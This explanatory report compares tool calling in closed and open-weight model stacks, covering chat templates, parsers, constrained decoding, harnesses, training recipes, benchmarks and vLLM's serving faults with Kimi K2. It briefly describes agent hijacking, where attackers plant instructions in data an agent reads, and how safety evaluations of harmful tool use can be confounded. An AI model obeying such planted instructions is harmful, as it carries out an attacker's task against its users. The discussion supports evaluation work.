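# Tool use in proprietary and open-weight language model stacks, and what the gap does to safety evaluation

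## How a language model calls a tool, and what the surrounding software does

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up the weather, run a program or send an email unless a developer connects it to tools such as search engines, code interpreters and business software. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and software outside the model carries out. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, where the model calls a tool, reads the result and goes on to the next step until it produces a final answer. The stack is the model plus all the software that makes it a working agent.

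Vendors of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights (the trained parameters) private, and customers can use the models only through the vendor's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Open source, in the strict sense, also requires the code and information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. As a result, anyone can read the format an open-weight model uses for tools, but outsiders cannot look up how much practice with tools its training included.

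A customer who buys a closed model gets much of the surrounding software with it, while users of open-weight models have to rent or assemble that software. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 points less often than closed ones. Yet on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work in a command line, Mozilla lists scores of 88.3 for the open-weight Kimi K3 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure isolates tool calling. The survey counts deployments, and vendors ran most of the benchmarks themselves. Following a call through the software that handles it shows where a gap could arise.

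### One weather lookup

Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4*, a guide to the company's open-weight Gemma models, works through a request for the current weather in Tokyo. The developer has a function called get_current_weather and describes it in a JSON schema, a standard text format for stating what data a program accepts. Slightly shortened, the schema looks like this:

```
{"name": "get_current_weather",
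 "description": "Gets the current weather.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "location": {"type": "string"},
     "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
   "required": ["location"]}}
```

The schema does not include the function's code. Software can generate the schema from the function's documentation, but Google warns that the generated version may describe a complicated argument only as an "object", so the model gets no information about which fields the object should contain.

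According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, so the schema has to become part of the prompt. The chat template puts it there by turning messages and tool definitions into the exact text format that the model learned to read in training. Gemma's template rewrites the schema as a compact declaration in its own notation. The template for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, turns the same kind of schema into a type definition that resembles TypeScript code, with the descriptions as comments. OpenAI advises developers to keep closely to this format, called harmony, and warns that without it gpt-oss "will not work correctly".

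The template closes the prompt with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the model starts generating. For the Tokyo question Gemma 4 produces the following raw text. The words in round brackets stand for special tokens, entries in the model's vocabulary that mark structure:

```
(call begins)call:get_current_weather{location:(quote)Tokyo, JP(quote)}(call ends)
```

The schema lists the unit as optional, and the model leaves it out. Another special token then signals that a result is due, and generation should stop there. The tool has not run yet. Hugging Face's *Tool use* says of this step that "A model cannot actually call the tool itself".

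Next comes the tool-call parser, the code that finds a call in the raw output and converts it into structured data. Google's version is a short search pattern. It looks for the opening marker, a function name, a pair of braces and the closing marker, and it hands the application this object:

```
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Tokyo, JP"}}
```

A program called the harness acts on this object. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model: it creates the prompts, executes the tools, stores the sessions and enforces the guardrails. In the weather example, the harness runs the function with "Tokyo, JP" and gets back a temperature of 15 and the word "sunny". Google's demonstration runs whichever function the model names. Google calls this potentially dangerous in production and recommends a fixed list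 of permitted tools, which makes the harness a natural place to refuse a call.

The harness then appends the call and its result to the conversation, the template turns everything into text again, and the model continues from there, answering that the weather in Tokyo is 15 degrees and sunny. With reasoning models, the harness must also send back the reasoning that came before the call. OpenAI normally tells developers to drop old reasoning from the prompt of gpt-oss, but makes an exception for tool calls, because the model may call a tool halfway through its reasoning and needs the earlier part to continue.

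Google's weather function is a stub that returns 15 degrees and sunshine for every city. In a second example, the model is asked whether Seoul is good for running, and it recommends a run based on the stub's output. The model's only access to the outside world is the text that the harness returns. This also makes agent hijacking possible, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent reads so that the agent does the attacker's task.

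### What a parser failure looks like

Suppose a limit on output length cuts off the Tokyo call just before its closing marker. Google's search pattern requires both markers, so it finds no match and returns an empty list. Because the list is empty, the program doesn't run the function, and the weather service receives no request. No error message appears, and the application is left with a line of text that a person would immediately recognise as an attempted call.

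A parser written for a different model family fails in the same way. When gpt-oss calls a weather tool, it writes the function's name in a header, declares that JSON follows, gives the arguments and ends with a special stop token. Google's pattern would not match that text, although the call is valid. The forum post *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* describes this kind of failure on a rented copy of the model. Short tasks worked, but on tasks with about five or more calls, a raw call would eventually come through unparsed, and the harness treated it as the final answer and ended the run. This is one user's report with no diagnosis, and it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

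A parser can also run without an error and still produce the wrong value. Google's demonstration code converts any value that looks like a number into a number, even if the model put it in quotation marks. In a weather lookup, the American postcode 02139 would reach the function as 2139. A log of tool calls would show a well-formed request with a bad argument, and anyone who read only the log would blame the model.

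### The layers, and who controls them

Serving software, the program that runs the weights and answers requests, can prevent some malformed calls through constrained decoding, which compiles the schema into rules about which tokens may come next. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) traces this process through the code of SGLang, one such program. At every step, the software sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, so the model cannot produce it. This guarantees only the call's form, and the call can still name the wrong city. According to the *Tool Calling* documentation for vLLM, another serving program, the developer gets "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

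Whether the guarantee applies depends on each stack's defaults. When the model is free to choose whether to call a tool, vLLM applies the constraint only if the developer has marked at least one tool as strict. Otherwise the model's output is unconstrained, and the parser extracts any calls it can find. For OpenAI's closed models, the company's *Function calling* says that the Responses interface converts every schema to strict mode where it can, unless the developer opts out, while the Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off by default. The same weather schema may therefore run with the guarantee on one stack and without it on another, and a comparison of the two models would reflect that difference.

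The vendor runs some tools, called hosted tools, on its own servers rather than in the customer's software. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists web search, web fetching and code execution among them. The vendor also runs the loop for these tools. One request can trigger several searches on Anthropic's servers, up to a limit on the number of rounds, and the customer receives the answer with a record of what ran. For a shell or a file editor, Anthropic publishes the schema, but the customer's program executes the command.

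Agents use many other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, data and services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. According to @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, MCP reduces the number of integrations for n models and m services from n × m towards n + m, because each side has to support only the one standard.

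The table shows who controls each layer. An inference provider is a company that charges a fee to serve a model, often an open-weight model developed by someone else. The operator is whoever runs a self-hosted model.

| Layer | Closed model | Open-weight model, rented | Open-weight model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Vendor | Provider runs a published copy | Operator runs a published copy and can alter it |
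| Chat template | Vendor | Model's developer writes it, provider applies it | Model's developer writes it, operator can replace it |
| Serving software | Vendor | Provider | Operator |
| Tool-call parser | Vendor | Provider | Operator |
| Constrained decoding | Vendor, with a switch for the customer | Provider | Operator |
| Hosted tools | Vendor | Provider, if it offers any | None unless the operator builds or buys them |
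| Harness | Customer, or vendor for hosted tools | Customer | Operator |
| Monitoring | Vendor sees requests, customer sees its own loop | Provider sees requests, customer sees its own loop | Operator alone |

The division of responsibility is most awkward when a customer rents an open-weight model from a hosting provider. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a provider that serves gpt-oss has to translate each request into the harmony format and return the model's reasoning so that the customer can send it back. A mistake in the translation causes "at minimum a worse function calling performance". OpenAI also notes that two names are in use for the field that carries the reasoning. The customer can't easily detect these problems. In the sample output of T-Systems' *Function calling*, which covers a rented copy of the open-weight GLM-5.3, a weather request yields a finished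 object with an identifier, a function name and arguments. The text field is empty, and there is no raw output to check the object against.

Operators who host a model themselves can inspect the whole stack, but they must also configure it, including the choice of parser. vLLM documents more than twenty parsers, and the right one can change between versions of the same model, as it does between GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7. Model families mark the start and end of a tool call differently, and the Llama 3.2 models don't mark them at all. *Gotcha*, a developer's note, records that the server rejects tool requests with an error if the operator names no parser at startup. Naming the wrong parser can make tool calls fail without an error.

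### Competing explanations of the gap

Developers and vendors point to different layers of the stack to explain why open-weight models seem worse at using tools. One explanation is training. Anthropic describes its schemas for the shell, the file editor and similar tools as "trained-in", meaning that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly these tools. It claims that Claude calls them more reliably, and recovers better from errors, than it would with a custom tool that does the same job, but it gives no figures for the difference. If training is the main cause, fixing every parser and template around an open-weight model will not close the gap.

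Others blame the serving software. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from vLLM, describes how vLLM's parser discarded a valid tool call from Kimi K2, an open-weight model by Moonshot AI, because the call's identifier was in an unexpected format. Moonshot's own service reformatted such identifiers before they reached the model. If this explanation is right, the same weights should call tools well on one host and badly on another, and fixing the software should close much of the gap.

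The hosted-services explanation is that a closed vendor can supply a search engine and a place to run code behind the call, while the user of an open-weight model may have nothing as good to connect. This could hold even if the weights are equally good and the calls are well formed. Mozilla attributes the difference in production rates to "tooling, not capability", which fits both this explanation and the serving one, and the survey data can't distinguish between them. Developers' most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure and computing, which need not involve tool calls, but 17% did say that the models performed too poorly.

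Grootendorst compares four open-source harnesses, the software that surrounds the model, and argues that the same model becomes a completely different agent in each. He suggests that the harness perhaps affects the output more than the model does. His comparison is based on source code, so it establishes that the harnesses work differently but not how much their success rates differ. If he is right, comparing a closed model in its vendor's harness with an open-weight model in a generic one measures the harnesses as much as the models.

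Several of these causes can operate at once, and it matters how much each contributes, especially to safety evaluators, who test a model in one stack and then draw conclusions about what it will do in other people's. If a test counts how often an agent carries out a harmful request, a count of zero may mean that the model refused, that it wrote the call but the parser lost it, or that the serving software made the call impossible to write. Li and colleagues report a case of the last kind, in which several open-weight models stopped calling tools when the developer also required the final answer to follow a JSON schema, though their output remained well formed. The finding comes from a single preprint with five test rounds per model and condition, but the mechanism is specific enough for others to check.

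A safety score that reflects training applies to every copy of the weights. A low capability score that reflects a serving fault is falsely reassuring, because someone who downloads the model may fix the fault and get a more capable agent without further training. If the score depends on hosted tools, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test, and the vendor can change the tools after the evaluators publish. If the harness accounts for most of the result, the score is a poor guide to how the same weights will perform in a different harness.

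## The case that closed models are trained to use tools better

OpenAI added function calling to its API in June 2023, with models fine-tuned for the purpose. Open-weight models had little comparable at the time. People who attribute the gap to training argue that this head start compounded. They say the closed labs went on to train models by trial and error in environments with many working tools, and learned from their own products where the models still failed.

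### How a model learns to use tools

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on transcripts of agents' runs, which contain the user's request, the agent's calls, the tools' results and the final answer. The training software adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the calls and the answer, but normally not to the tools' results, because the model will never have to write those. The model learns the call format and when a call is worth making. But the transcripts mostly show successful runs by other agents, so the model gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

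Reinforcement learning supplies that practice. The model attempts a task several times with working tools, a checker scores each attempt, and the training software makes the better attempts more likely. Closed laboratories publish few details of how they do this, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the rule for its open-weight model K2 in full. For a task x, the software samples K attempts, y_1 to y_K, from the current model π_old. It gives each attempt a reward r and works out the mean reward r̄. Then it adjusts the new model π_θ to make the average of this expression over the K attempts as small as possible:

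```
( r(x, y_i) − r̄(x) − τ · log[ π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ] )²
```

The fraction is the factor by which the attempt's probability changes, and τ is a positive constant that limits the size of the change. The expression reaches zero when the logarithm of that factor equals (r − r̄)/τ. If two of four attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other two fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.5. With τ set to 1, the rule pushes the probability of each success up by a factor of about 1.65 and the probability of each failure down to about 0.61 of what it was. Because the reward covers a whole attempt, the rule doesn't identify which call went wrong, and the model needs many attempts before misplaced credit and blame average out.

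If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the rule doesn't change the model. Developers therefore need tasks that the current model solves only some of the time, and they have to replace those tasks as the model improves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies controlling difficulty as a recurring problem in generating such tasks. One pipeline it describes keeps making questions harder until a strong web-browsing agent fails.

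### Why the closed laboratories led

This kind of trial and error uses a lot of computing power, because the model attempts each task several times and each attempt may involve dozens of tool calls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, about eleven times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. It has more confidence in its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, which is nearly six times the Kimi figure. These estimates cover all training, so they show which companies had the computing power for more practice with tools, but not how much of it each company used that way.

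Environments are the other large expense. Moonshot's report lists cost, complexity, privacy and access as reasons real services are hard to use for training at scale. A developer cannot send ten thousand practice orders to a real shop, for example. For software engineering, Moonshot built its own sandboxes, which are isolated computers where an agent can run code safely, and it can operate more than 10,000 at once. Even with sandboxes, expensive processors can sit idle while a tool runs, so Moonshot runs many attempts in parallel and pauses the longest ones, resuming them in the next round of training.

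Usage data is harder to assess. A vendor that runs both the model and its hosted tools can see which calls fail and which tasks users retry, while the developer of an open-weight model gets no data from people who run it on their own machines. How much of this data the vendor may train on depends on its terms with customers, and outsiders can't measure the benefit. The closed vendors' lead in traffic has also shrunk. According to Mozilla, in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the most-requested developer on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. DeepSeek can't learn from some of that traffic, though, because it runs on other companies' servers.

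The best direct evidence that training matters comes from an experiment on open-weight models. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) tested 16 open and 8 closed models, largely from the generation of GPT-4o, on calls to real web services. The open models did substantially worse. Common errors included calling tools that did not exist and leaving out parameters. Fine-tuning open models on 15,790 tool-calling tasks improved their results markedly, and the improvement carried over to other benchmarks and to tools from outside the training domains. The weights changed while the tools and scoring stayed the same, so the training must have caused the gain. It is less clear that open-weight models still lack such training, since the ones tested are about two years old. Closed models also wrote the candidate answers in the training set,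 so the open models were partly learning from the closed laboratories.

### Moonshot's recipe for Kimi K2

Open-weight developers reply that software can generate most of the training data that closed labs had to collect. Moonshot used a software pipeline to produce tens of thousands of training examples for K2, which it released in July 2025.

Moonshot's pipeline starts with the specifications of more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub. Moonshot generated over 20,000 more tools by choosing broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, identifying specific applications within each, and writing tools for them. These invented tools don't need working code because a simulator later answers the calls.

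Next, Moonshot created thousands of distinct agents by combining the tools into different sets and writing a system prompt for each. Each agent received tasks ranging from simple to complex. Every task had a rubric specifying what counts as success, which patterns of tool use to expect and what to check along the way.

The pipeline uses language models in every role to turn a task into a transcript. One model plays a user with a particular personality and speaking style, and another plays the agent. The tool simulator returns realistic results and tracks their effects, so if the agent books the last room in a hotel, a later search should find no vacancy. It also produces partial failures and odd cases at random. A judge model grades each transcript against the rubric, and Moonshot keeps only those that pass. Moonshot used real sandboxes where it thought a simulation would not be faithful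 enough, mainly in coding, and checked the work by running software tests. It then used the transcripts that passed for supervised fine-tuning of K2, which was followed by reinforcement learning.

Moonshot then compared K2 with other models, all with extended reasoning switched off. On the telecoms part of τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service, K2 scored 65.8, against 57.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 32.5 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. Opus 4 led K2 on the retail part, 81.8 to 70.6, and on the airline part, 60.0 to 56.5. GPT-4.1 beat K2 on ACEBench, another test of tool calling. Moonshot claims that K2 substantially outperformed every model in the comparison on these benchmarks, but its own table contradicts that. Still, the open-weight K2 came close to the closed models of its day with mostly synthetic practice.

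Other developers have taken the same route. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports for Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 all describe synthetic data as central to reinforcement learning for agents. None of these developers released the data or described in detail how they made it, so other groups can follow Moonshot's outline but can't reproduce its work exactly. Moonshot followed K2 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version that can make hundreds of tool calls in sequence and reason between them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques for agentic tool use*.

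The most recent recipe, in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, automates more of the work. One pipeline starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds a working environment with checked tasks. Another bases its tasks on O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Its developers wanted to use real MCP servers but found them unstable and subject to usage limits at scale, so a language model simulates the tools here too. Before answering a call, the model checks that the required arguments are present, that the agent hasn't invented any, and that their types match the schema.

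A model trained on simulated tools may not learn to handle everything real tools do. A real service may cut a result short or reject a call because its schema has changed, and a simulator will produce such behaviour only if somebody thought to include it. If closed laboratories have more real environments, their models should do better on these cases, but no published comparison tests this directly.

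### How far behind open-weight models are

If closed models have a lasting advantage in training, open-weight models should stay well behind them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was about three months, so the lag has stayed short but has not closed. The index measures general ability, and many of its benchmarks involve no tools.

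The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on cyberattacks, which depend heavily on tools. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months. On 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

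AISI also ran the models on a simulated corporate network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released. The headline range therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

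Newer estimates are less favourable to open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The Decoder raises distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as a possible explanation. A developer who relies on distillation could catch up quickly on common tasks but still lag on tasks for which the closed models' outputs offer few examples.

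Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. However, according to the analysis, people who run private tests often rent open-weight models from third-party providers to keep their questions secret, and a faulty provider would make the gap look larger than it is.

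### Tool use on MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, measures tool use more directly. It has 1,000 tasks that experts wrote for 36 real MCP servers, which together provide 220 tools. In one sample task, the agent must look up the IPO prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google and calculate how far the lowest was below the highest. The request never names a tool. On average, the agent gets about 15 tools per task and needs about four of them, and nearly all tasks require tools from at least two servers.

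A judge model compares the final answer with a list of factual claims and scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The agent passes if the average score is at least 0.75. Only the final answer counts, so the agent can reach it by any sequence of tool calls.

In April 2026 Scale AI changed the rules. It upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls, because a turn limit penalises models that make one call at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 had led with 62.3% under the old rules, and its score in the current table is 69.8%. These are some of the current entries, with the diagnosis that Bandi and colleagues' software made of each model's failures:

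| Model | Weights | Tasks passed | Share of failures due to tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Closed | 82.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 79.1% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 78.2% | 27.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 75.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 75.3% | 33.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 64.4% | 36.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 58.1% | 45.9% |
| o3 Pro | Closed | 44.5% | 57.6% |
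| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 40.2% | 46.7% |

GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model, ties with GPT-5.5. Changing the judge moves a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points, so even the gap between GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 is uncertain. The closed models differ from one another far more than the best of them differ from GLM-5.1. A closed laboratory's resources evidently don't guarantee good tool use, since OpenAI's o3 Pro, a strong reasoning model, made no tool calls in about 40% of its failed runs on tasks that can't be solved without tools.

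Across all 20 models, 63.3% of failures happened after or apart from the tool calls, for instance because the agent stopped too early or misread what it had found. Multiplying the last two columns shows that GLM-5.1 failed about 9% of all tasks because of mistakes with tool calls, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 7%. If closed laboratories have a training advantage among the strongest models, little of it now lies in writing valid calls. Training could still explain a difference in how well models judge when to stop and how to combine results.

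The 20 models don't include newer releases such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and narrower tests of those give mixed results. Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework project, found that GLM-5.3 completed 50 of 63 coding runs, eight more than GLM-5.2 and as many as Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Opus 5 completed 58. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% and Kimi K3 passed none. An attempt passes only if it satisfies 95% of the rubric, so a model that gets most of the work right can still score near zero.

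### A randomised comparison at work

Benchmarks use prepared tasks, but the marketing-data company Funnel compared two models on its employees' real questions. The employees used an internal agent that queries company databases and customer conversations. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, Armin Catovic (2026) reports that the company assigned each new task at random to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. Random assignment kept users from sending the harder questions to the model they trusted more, and both models had the same tools.

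GLM-5.2 was faster per model call, at 7.8 seconds against 18.1 for Opus. But it made an average of 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer overall. In two runs it repeated a single successful database query, 113 times in one and 254 in the other. In one of these runs, the tool showed only the first 20 rows of the result, and GLM-5.2 kept running the query to try to get the rest.

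This looks like a weakness that more practice with real tools would remove, and Catovic saw similar tendencies in Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8. But he also partly blames the harness. Some of Funnel's saved instructions referred to database tables that didn't exist, the tool descriptions were ambiguous, and nothing stopped an agent from repeating itself. Opus got past most of these faults. Catovic adds that GLM-5.2 later worked well and Funnel has since moved to GLM-5.3.

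He doesn't report the number of tasks or how often each model gave a correct answer. The two extreme runs could account for part of the difference in averages. If GLM-5.2 had handled 100 tasks, for example, those 367 repeated queries alone would add almost four calls to its mean.

### Scores that mix the model with its tooling

Kotlin's leaderboard of coding agents, updated on 20 November 2026, shows a similar difference in step counts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.3% of tasks in an average of 24 steps, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 67.7% in 57 and Kimi K3 solved 66.7% in 63. These counts can't show which model uses tools more efficiently, because the models ran in different harnesses. Opus ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the two open-weight models ran in OpenCode. In a third harness, Junie, Opus 5.5 combined with a smaller OpenAI model took 82 steps.

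MCP-Atlas controls more of this by giving every model the same task, tools and call budget, but the code that connects each model to its tools still differs by provider. Scale also ran some of the models through the hosting company Fireworks AI, and AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models it tested. Any errors caused by a host's faulty template or parser would count against the model. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*, a vendor's compilation, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.2% in Anthropic's own run and about 77.8% in a run by Z.ai, the developer of GLM. The second score puts Opus 4.8 less than a point ahead of GLM-5.2.

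Zhang and Zhu could attribute their improvement to training because they had the weights and could change them while keeping the test the same. Outsiders cannot repeat that experiment on closed models, or run them on the same serving software as an open-weight model to see how much of their lead remains.

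## The case that open models are let down by the software that serves them

Anyone can keep an open-weight model's weights fixed and change the server. Moonshot AI and engineers who work on vLLM have done this with Kimi K2, and they argue that many apparent failures of open-weight models are faults in the serving software.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in this argument, because it competes with other companies to sell access to K2. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that trust in open models will collapse if users can't distinguish "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations". An engineer working with the vLLM team published more persuasive evidence, a detailed account of why K2 failed on vLLM's own software.

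### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Moonshot publishes a test for companies that host its K2 model. It consists of 4,000 requests, each with a conversation and a list of available tools. The test records whether the model calls a tool or answers in text, and checks the arguments of each call against the tool's schema. On Moonshot's own service, K2 made 1,286 tool calls with no schema errors. When an engineer ran K2 on vLLM 0.11.0, it made 218 valid calls, or 17% of Moonshot's number. vLLM's account attributes the shortfall to three faults.

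The most damaging problem was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. K2's chat template adds this marker, which opens the model's turn, only if the serving software passes an option called add_generation_prompt. For security reasons, vLLM passed only the options that a template function lists by name. K2's function accepted this option through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM dropped it without reporting an error. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and K2 continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply.

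The engineer found this by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface that skipped vLLM's template step. Most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then listed the option by name in K2's published files, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM so that it would pass standard options of this kind.

Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A model often calls a tool without writing anything to the user, which leaves the message's text field empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list containing one empty item, because it stores all messages in a standard form. K2's template expected text, so it printed the list itself into the prompt, and K2 read this before the earlier call:

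```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

An agent that calls tools silently would collect one of these fragments per call. Moonshot changed the template to check whether it has received text or a list.

The remaining fault was the strict parser, which discarded calls with unusual identifiers. K2's official format puts "functions." before the tool's name and a running number after it, as in functions.search:2, but K2 sometimes wrote only search:2. The parser split the identifier at the full stop and took the second part, so an identifier without a full stop raised an error and vLLM lost the whole call. According to the Kimi team, K2 tends to write such identifiers when the conversation contains calls from another system that formats them differently. The team recommended that users and hosts rename old identifiers, as Moonshot's own service does, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser.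 Repairing the prompts also made the odd identifiers less common.

Blaming vLLM alone would be unfair, because Moonshot made the main repairs to the prompts in its own files. K2's template and vLLM each worked by their own rules, but the rules didn't match. People who downloaded K2 before the repairs still have the old template unless they have updated it.

### What the repairs achieved

The engineer ran the test again after the repairs:

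| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema errors | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Share of calls valid | 100% | 87.9% | 76.0% |

The number of valid calls rose more than fourfold, but the share of calls that were valid fell. The post's prose gives slightly different counts, with 971 valid calls and 316 errors. The figures here come from its table, where valid calls and errors add up to the stated total of 1,325.

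The test also measures whether K2 calls tools on the same occasions as it does on Moonshot's service. A true positive (TP) is a request where both copies call a tool. A false positive (FP) is one where only the tested copy does, and a false negative (FN) is one where only Moonshot's does. Precision and recall follow from these counts, and the F1 score combines the two:

```
precision P = TP / (TP + FP) = 81.96%
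recall    R = TP / (TP + FN) = 85.24%

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
   = (2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524) / (0.8196 + 0.8524)
   = 83.57%

schema accuracy = valid calls / all calls
                = 1,007 / 1,325 = 76.0%
```

These percentages imply that the vLLM copy made about 1,086 of its 1,325 tool calls on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool, and about 239 where Moonshot's service answered in text. The vLLM copy made no call on about 188 requests where Moonshot's service did.

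F1 measures agreement with Moonshot's service, not correctness. If Moonshot's service runs a pointless search, a host that skips it scores lower. Models also choose tokens partly at random, so two faultless servers would disagree on some requests. The post doesn't compare two runs of Moonshot's own service this way, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement is due to faults in the hosts' software.

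### The Enforcer, then and now

Many of the schema errors had a different cause. K2 sometimes called tools that weren't in the current request, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with the Enforcer, a component that uses constrained decoding to block every tool name that isn't in the request, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

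So K2 achieves its record of zero errors only with the Enforcer. The weights alone do make this mistake, but Moonshot's customers never see it. The same could be true of closed models, whose customers also see only the output of the vendor's software.

vLLM has since added an equivalent, the strict setting for tools. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation states that the software applies no schema constraint when the model is free to choose whether to call a tool. The 76% result predates the strict setting, so it doesn't show how well K2 would do on vLLM now.

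The new constraint relies on structural tags, which MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes. MLC develops XGrammar, a constrained-decoding library that both vLLM and SGLang use. A structural tag leaves the model's reasoning and ordinary text unrestricted, but once the model writes the marker that opens a tool call, it can continue only with the name of an available tool and arguments in the right format. MLC tested four models on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, and every call matched its schema. The calls also became more accurate, especially those of the smaller models, though MLC was evaluating its own software.

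NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, a serving system that can run vLLM, lists K2's parser among those tested with structural tags. With parsers that don't support the tags, Dynamo still accepts the request but falls back on ordinary parsing, so a developer may not notice that the guarantee is gone.

The constraint can also hide a mistake. Suppose K2 starts a tool call to request a picture, but the only available tools are a search engine and a calculator. The constraint prevents K2 from naming an image generator, so it has to call one of the two available tools. The test would count that call as valid.

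### Differences between inference providers

The engineer's case covers one model on one version of vLLM. Moonshot had noticed a wider problem among the companies that host K2. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) complains that performance varied between providers and that customers had no easy way to check. Moonshot later expanded its tool-call test into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with Kimi K2.6 and which has six parts:

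| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the provider enforces the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Whether image input works at all, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the provider prepares images correctly |
| AIME2025 | Long answers, which expose memory faults and damage from compressing the weights |
| K2VV ToolCall | F1 and schema accuracy for tool calls |
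| SWE-Bench | A complete run as a coding agent |

A provider must pass pre-verification before the other checks begin. Moonshot hasn't released the SWE-Bench part of the evaluation because it depends on a sandbox. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 processors each, or roughly 240 processor-hours. A hosting company can run that, but few customers would do so just to choose a provider.

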